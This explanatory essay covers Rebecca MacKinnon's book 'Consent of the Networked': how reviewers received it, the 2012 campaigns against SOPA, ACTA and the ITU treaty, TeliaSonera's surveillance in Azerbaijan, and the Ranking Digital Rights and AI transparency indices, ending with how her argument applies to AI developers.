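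Most reviewers valued the reporting but disagreed about the remedies. Doctorow wrote that MacKinnon "lays out a roadmap", and Micah Sifry, who had questioned her at MIT, also found a workable one. In her review, *Consent of the Networked*, in the Spanish journal Prisma Social, the communications researcher Ruth de Frutos García commended proposals she considered realistic and feasible. Mueller, by contrast, called the book "a plea, not a recipe" and wrote that it calls for political innovation but proposes none. Carnegie Council's *Globalizing Censorship* had described it as a "cyber-manifesto", but Mueller thought it lacked the definite programme that a manifesto needs. Stanley credits MacKinnon with a clear guide to what people should do, yet concludes that she offers no real solutions.

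### Is the remedy too thin?

Mueller's complaint is right about users but less fair about companies. MacKinnon is fairly specific about what a company should do: publish its dealings with governments, study the risks to its users and let outsiders check. She is much vaguer about how users could make an unwilling company do these things.

The Mother Jones reviewer pressed this point from the left, asking whether the labour and environmental movements had ever really held corporate power to account, since companies often responded to national campaigns by moving their abuses overseas. The reviewer also wondered what internet activism should look like when users are at once the customers, the producers and the product. This review came closer than most to calling MacKinnon too soft on companies. The Toronto Review of Books reviewer noted that she trusted companies' policies more than any government's,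 but also thought her too hostile to online commerce.

MacKinnon's use of workers and environmentalists as models for internet users makes the difficulty worse. Those movements used strikes, boycotts and shareholder campaigns, but they secured many of their gains through legislation, such as limits on working hours and the American Clean Air Act of 1970. To copy them, internet users will also need laws, and MacKinnon has less faith in laws than those movements had.

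Thierer complains that MacKinnon never explains which regulation she would accept. Her call for research and wide consultation partly answers him, but it concerns how to make a law, not when one is needed. The only test he finds in the book is whether people can trust the motives of legislators and regulators, and he calls that test subjective. He adds that anyone who invites regulation for a good cause will also get it for bad ones.

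Most of MacKinnon's positions fit a better test, though she does not state it. She supported rules that restrain what companies may do to their users, such as privacy rules, and feared laws that make companies police their users for the state, such as copyright laws. Thierer wanted a firewall between governments and online communities, so he could accept her objection to the second kind. He would still reject the privacy rules, but he could not fairly call her choice of laws arbitrary.

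### The victories of 2012

The afterword offers three campaigns as evidence that users can act. The first defeated the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) and its Senate companion, the PROTECT IP Act. MacKinnon writes that SOPA would have compelled social media companies to monitor and censor users to prevent copyright infringement. Both bills would have let the Attorney General order the blocking of websites anywhere in the world. On 18 January 2012 Wikipedia and thousands of other sites went dark for a day, and large numbers of Americans wrote to and phoned their representatives. Within two days more than 200 members of Congress opposed the bills, and the sponsors, who had expected to win easily three months earlier, shelved them.

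The second campaign was against the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA), a copyright and trademark treaty that the United States, the European Union and other governments had at first negotiated in secret. Protests began in Poland in late January and spread to more than 200 European cities. MacKinnon says that the EU and 22 of its members had signed in late 2011, but they signed on 26 January 2012, after the Polish protests had begun. The European Parliament rejected the treaty overwhelmingly on 4 July.

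The third took place in Dubai in December, when the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, met to revise its treaty. China, Russia, Iran and others wanted to give it authority over internet domain names, which a non-governmental body called ICANN managed. Other proposals would have made internet companies pay telecommunications companies when users visited their sites. Activists published leaked drafts, and the organisers had to open documents and meetings to the public. Democratic governments blocked these proposals, but opponents thought the final text's references to the internet still gave the agency some role in governing it. Fifty-five countries left without signing, which MacKinnon counts as an incomplete success. Eighty-nine countries signed, including democracies such as Brazil, Mexico and South Korea.

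She argues that activists, powerful companies and sympathetic officials worked together in each campaign. Without such an alliance, Russia's government easily passed new censorship and surveillance measures in 2012. In China, companies sided with the state, partly because censorship kept out their foreign competitors.

These victories are evidence against the charge that internet users will not organise. They do little to rebut Mueller or Mother Jones, because in all three campaigns the opponents were governments and the copyright industry, and Google was among the leaders. Internet companies had their own reasons to fight SOPA, which threatened their business. They acted differently when their interests were different. MacKinnon told Newcomb and colleagues that many American businesses supported the Cyber Intelligence Sharing and Protection Act, a 2012 bill that critics feared would let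 the National Security Agency spy on Americans without accountability. The allies who had beaten SOPA also disagreed fiercely over whether government should regulate the companies' use of personal data.

MacKinnon concedes part of this, since she thought entrenched surveillance was harder to fight than a new bill. An attempt to build an alliance against such surveillance began slowly. In October 2012 the campaign group Privacy International and Google hosted a meeting in Brussels to draft principles for lawful surveillance, such as necessity, proportionality and notice to the user. By January 2013 only a few campaign groups had signed the principles, and Google had not yet endorsed them.

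### TeliaSonera in Azerbaijan

The case of TeliaSonera, a telecommunications company partly owned by the Swedish state, shows what voluntary commitments can do about surveillance already in place. In April 2012 the Swedish television programme *Uppdrag Granskning*, drawing on informants inside the company, reported that its Azerbaijani subsidiary, Azercell, had installed "black boxes" that let the authorities monitor all mobile traffic in real time without warrants. Azercell also gave security personnel an office on its premises. When a reporter asked about TeliaSonera's business in Belarus, Sweden's foreign minister, Carl Bildt, replied that a working mobile network there helped the opposition more than the regime.

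TeliaSonera had taken part in the early talks that led to the GNI but decided not to join, saying the body was too focused on internet companies. After the broadcast it acknowledged the risks to human rights and brought in the Danish Institute for Human Rights to help assess them. It also helped bring eleven telecommunications companies together for talks on privacy and free expression. MacKinnon gives it some credit for these efforts, but she insists that they will not be credible until the companies work with local activists and accept independent assessment.

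She asks whether TeliaSonera would have behaved differently as a GNI member. An impact assessment might have warned the company before boxes were installed that gave officials direct access to its network. After that, the GNI's procedures would have helped little, because they mostly cover how a company responds to officials' requests. Officials with direct access don't need to make requests, so the company has none to refuse or to count in a transparency report.

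The law had more force when it applied. In 2017 the company, by then called Telia, agreed to pay $965 million to settle bribery cases over its business in Uzbekistan, but the surveillance in Azerbaijan brought no such penalty. Telia joined the GNI the same year, and in 2018 it sold its stake in Azercell to a company owned by the Azerbaijani state.

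## How far did the book's framing carry into debates about algorithms and AI?

In 2013 MacKinnon founded Ranking Digital Rights (RDR), which scores technology and telecommunications companies publicly, whereas the GNI's assessors work largely in confidence. Most of the book's traceable influence on AI has come through RDR, which other researchers have used as a model for scoring AI developers. Many people have also made claims about AI companies that resemble MacKinnon's, but there is no sign that they took them from her.

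### Turning accountability into a score

Ranking Digital Rights' *Who We Are* calls *Consent of the Networked* the project's "source code" and describes transparency as the first step to accountability. MacKinnon recalled in an interview with Ranking Digital Rights that some companies tried in 2013 to talk her out of a public ranking, though several later pointed to their own results with approval. The first index appeared in November 2015, according to the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Ranking Digital Rights*.

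Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) divides users' rights into indicators, and each indicator into questions called elements. One element, for example, is whether a company discloses how many complaints it received about violations of rights. Researchers read what the company has published and award full, partial or no credit for each element, according to RDR's *Call for Feedback* (2023). They average the elements to score each indicator, then combine the indicator scores into a total. If a company earns full credit on one of four elements, half credit on another and none on the other two, it scores 37.5 per cent on that indicator.

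The researchers ignore unpublished policies and journalists' reports, so a company can lose marks because it never wrote down a good practice, or gain marks for a promise it breaks. Some elements reward the content of a policy as well as its publication. RDR has long asked companies not to train algorithms on personal information unless users explicitly opt in, which is stricter than European data protection law.

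That demand belongs to a later stage of the project. The book was mostly about what companies deleted, exposed or handed to governments, and much less about what they recommended. RDR took up recommendation in two 2020 reports on the advertising business model. Nathalie Maréchal and Ellery Roberts Biddle wrote the first, *It's Not Just the Content, It's the Business Model*, and MacKinnon co-wrote the second, *Getting to the Source of Infodemics*. The reports argued that false or hateful posts do much of their harm because algorithms spread them, that companies build such algorithms because they sell attention and personal data to advertisers, and that lawmakers should therefore address the business model before making companies liable for individual posts. The second report called on Congress to pass a strong federal privacy law, a larger role for legislation than MacKinnon had proposed in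 2012.

RDR added indicators on algorithms and targeted advertising the same year. Most companies' scores fell because they had published almost nothing on either subject. Scores are therefore hard to compare over long periods. Alphabet, Google's parent company, dropped from 65 per cent in 2017 to 49 per cent in 2025, partly because the test became harder.

MacKinnon left Ranking Digital Rights at the end of May 2021 (Biddle, 2021, *Ranking Digital Rights pays tribute to departing founder Rebecca MacKinnon*), so her successors produced the later rankings. In January 2024 the project moved from New America, the Washington think tank that had housed it, to the World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that ranks 2,000 large companies on their contribution to the UN's development goals. Ranking Digital Rights said the move was a chance to join a broader international coalition.

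### The 2025 ranking

The next full ranking of technology companies came out in April 2025. It covered 14 companies and 43 of their services, and its researchers examined more than 300 aspects of company policy, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *2025 RDR Index spotlights stagnation from Big Tech despite seismic shifts* (2025). Microsoft came first with 50 per cent, the same score as in 2022. Altiorem's summary of the data, *Ranking digital rights*, puts Alphabet at 49 per cent and Meta at 47, with Amazon and the Russian network VK last at 27.

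X, formerly Twitter, fell from first place to seventh, the largest drop in the ranking's history. Ranking Digital Rights' *The 2025 RDR Index* (2025) reports that after Elon Musk took the company private, it closed its human rights team, published no transparency report in 2022 or 2023, and removed many of the old ones from its site. The company's disclosures over the previous decade had been voluntary, so they continued only while its owners wanted them to.

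The average score on algorithms was 21 per cent. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, scored highest with 38 per cent, followed by Alibaba with 36, while Apple, Amazon, Samsung and Tencent each got 8. Fewer than half the companies showed that they assessed how their algorithms affect human rights. Ndiwalana notes in *User data fuels Big Tech's algorithms, and there's no opting out* that this was also true in 2020 and 2022.

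Her results for voice assistants show that transparency may have little to do with consent. Alibaba's AliGenie scored highest of the four assistants on algorithmic transparency, yet it used people's data to develop algorithms by default and gave them no way to refuse. Amazon's Alexa and Apple's Siri tied for last, but they were the only two that let users control whether their data trained the assistants' algorithms. RDR therefore went too far when it stated in its press release that users had no way to opt out.

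The Chinese results also complicate MacKinnon's preference for public pressure over law. In 2022 China began requiring providers of influential recommendation systems to file information about their algorithms with the government, and Alibaba responded by explaining the main principles of its algorithms to users. RDR attributes the wider improvement at Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent to both a regulatory crackdown and foreign investors. Baidu's score rose even though, like the other two, it disclosed nothing about the Chinese government's demands for censorship or user data. Its chief executive had received a "self-discipline" award in 2009 for the company's censorship.

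Telecommunications companies did worse on algorithms. Ucciferri reports in *Signal vs. noise* that the twelve in RDR's 2026 ranking averaged 15 per cent across 36 questions on the subject. Only half committed to human rights in developing and using algorithms. For the first time all twelve disclosed some kind of human rights assessment, but they had become less open about network shutdowns and government censorship since 2022. Some had begun to leave the forums where companies and campaigners discuss government pressure, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *2026 RDR Index reveals uneven progress and persistent transparency gaps* (2026).

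### A lower bar for generative AI

In 2023 RDR drafted indicators for generative AI services such as ChatGPT and planned to publish a scorecard that autumn. The draft carried over much of MacKinnon's programme. Companies would have to assess risks to human rights, hear complaints, let users appeal account restrictions, and consult the groups their services affect.

Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) found consent harder to apply to the large models behind these services, known as foundation models. Developers train them on huge quantities of text and images copied from the web, much of it by or about people nobody asked. RDR concluded that most developers could not possibly obtain opt-in consent from all these people. It kept the strict standard for the smaller amounts of data that a company uses to adapt a model to its own service, but lowered it for the foundation model itself. A company could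 earn full credit there if the model's developer clearly explained why it had been unable to ask for consent.

This was a practical decision, since a test that every company fails gives none of them a reason to improve. But the draft would have given full marks to a developer that gave good reasons for not asking for consent, even if it gave them after using the data. That is much less than the consent MacKinnon has in mind when she compares companies to rulers.

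The 2025 ranking included Alexa and Siri but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. In the first half of 2026, RDR left the World Benchmarking Alliance and became independent, with the non-profit Superbloom Design as its fiscal sponsor. Ranking Digital Rights' *RDR embraces autonomy and community power* promises a new programme on the transparency, power and partnerships of generative AI companies. It attributes the break to pressure on groups like RDR to lower their standards, accept corporate money or put survival first, at a time when funding cuts and hostile laws had closed many of them. It does not accuse the alliance of any of this, and thanks it for supporting the change. MacKinnon came back as one of four "community advisors", who are to help form a council and design democratic ways of running the project. That would begin to address an earlier complaint about the GNI, that nobody had elected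 the people who judge the companies.

### MacKinnon's own work on AI

MacKinnon led global policy advocacy at the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, from 2021 to 2025, between leaving RDR and returning to it as an adviser. Her focus moved from the companies she had criticised to the best-known example of what she had called the digital commons. Volunteers write Wikipedia and make and enforce most of its rules. In a 2024 open letter on the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement then under negotiation, the foundation and its affiliates asked governments to protect communities that run public-interest projects online, and to ensure that AI supports the people who create such content and does not replace them. The letter was an institutional statement, but it applied her old concern for the commons to AI.

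In 2026 MacKinnon became a fellow of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on the internet and society, for a term from 9 March to 31 August. According to the centre's *BKC Announces New Fellows for Spring 2026*, she would study the future of freedom and democracy in the age of AI and start work on a sequel to *Consent of the Networked*. The centre gave no title or publication date for it. MacKinnon evidently thinks the 2012 argument bears on AI, but the announcement does not indicate how much of it she would keep.

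### Borrowed methods and similar claims

Legal scholars have worked on two questions that MacKinnon left open. The first is how to tell when a company governs badly. In *Lawless* (2019), the Australian scholar Nicolas Suzor judges platforms by rule-of-law standards, such as whether they have clear rules, apply them equally and give users a fair hearing. These standards are easier to apply than MacKinnon's idea of consent, and they do not depend on treating Facebook as a state. The second question, which Thierer raised, is whether a company without police or prisons can be sovereign at all. The American scholar Julie Cohen takes the possibility more seriously than he did. She observes that the largest platforms have populations of users and borders enforced by software, and that they deal with governments somewhat as states do. Suzor and Cohen belong to a large literature on platform power,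 so a resemblance to MacKinnon's book does not by itself show that it influenced them.

The link to the Foundation Model Transparency Index is better documented. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023), in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored ten AI developers on 100 indicators and named RDR's index, along with the UN's Human Development Index, as an iconic example of the method. The paper drew on RDR, so the book's influence here is indirect. Several of the indicators nonetheless closely match the concerns of MacKinnon's chapter on Facebook. They cover whether a developer justifies its enforcement actions, lets users appeal and reports inquiries from governments. The developers averaged 37 points out of 100, and none offered a way for people to seek redress for harm.

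*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reported that the average score rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to 40 in 2025. Much of the rise came from a new procedure that asked developers to submit reports, which led them to publish information they had previously withheld. The 2025 average is harder to compare with the 2024 one because the new edition revised the indicators and added companies that scored badly, such as xAI. But most of the companies scored in both years also declined, with Meta losing 29 points and OpenAI 14.

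The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses a similar technique for a different purpose. Seven experts graded nine AI companies on 37 indicators of responsible conduct, in the hope that visible differences between the companies would put reputational pressure on them. MacKinnon relied on the same kind of pressure, but so do many rankings, and nothing connects this one to her.

The same is true of two recent arguments about AI and political authority. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) criticises both European and American regulation of AI as "administration without consent", and calls for representative institutions that speak for the people AI systems affect. This goes further than MacKinnon, who did not want elections inside companies. In September 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the General Assembly that the world was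 seeing "an extraordinary transfer of power away from governments" to a few corporations and individuals (Hendrix, 2026, *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI*). His description resembles MacKinnon's chapter on the sovereigns of cyberspace, but he was worried about governments losing power, while she was worried about citizens and did not want the power simply handed back to governments.

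### Does the argument fit AI developers?

MacKinnon's description of private rule-making fits AI developers well. A developer decides what its model will refuse to do, which uses to forbid and whose account to close, and it usually judges disputes about these decisions itself. In the 2023 index, developers earned on average only 44 per cent of the points for disclosing their usage policies and how they enforced them.

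Her reply to the objection that users can leave fits AI less well. Political organisers were stuck on Facebook because the public was there. A person who dislikes one chatbot can try another without losing touch with anyone, although switching will become harder as assistants accumulate personal histories and employers build particular models into their work. The people with the least choice may be those who never signed up. Their writing or photographs may have helped train a model, or an organisation may use one to make decisions about them, and they have no account to close. Existing users can also have little choice. Ndiwalana cites the 2024 protests over a change to Meta's privacy policy that let it train AI on years of users' data without asking them.

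The principle of consent of the networked covers all these people, because it is about everyone whose rights a company affects. But MacKinnon wanted users to organise and bargain as customers, and people who are not customers cannot threaten to take their business elsewhere. Bargaining power is also uneven among customers. Wan and colleagues found that IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which sell mainly to businesses, averaged 78 points, while companies that sell to the public did much worse. Business customers can probably demand information before they sign a contract, which someone opening a chatbot account cannot do.

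Her evidence on free speech needs more adaptation. Facebook and Baidu were intermediaries that silenced people by deleting their posts, whereas a model's refusal to answer deletes nobody's speech. A refusal may still keep information from people, and a government could pressure a model's developer much as the Chinese authorities pressured Baidu, so MacKinnon's warning about states using companies as deputies still applies. But Mueller's defence of private editors is stronger for AI models, because a developer is closer to a publisher deciding what to print than to a telephone company cutting off a caller.

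MacKinnon's digital commons has a partial counterpart in open models, which anyone can download and adapt. But her commons also let people see how it worked, and open models often don't. In 2023, developers of open models were clearly more transparent than developers of closed ones. In 2025, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 points for transparency, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are far more influential, averaged 30.

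The record of AI developers also gives little reason to hope that publicity will be enough. Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the subjects about which companies are most secretive, and they suggest that governments may have to intervene. Companies that signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI scored slightly higher than those that did not, but this is weak evidence for regulation because more open companies may have been more willing to sign.

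MacKinnon's 2012 argument does not cover the danger that people could lose control of AI. She assumed that companies controlled what they had built, so the task was to hold them accountable for how they used it. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned the UN Security Council that "we could lose control of the future to AI" if it moved too fast for people to follow, as Hendrix reported. Outside inspection of the kind MacKinnon proposed might help detect such a loss of control, and some developers already let independent evaluators test their models before release. But users' consent alone cannot make a company accountable for decisions it no longer controls.
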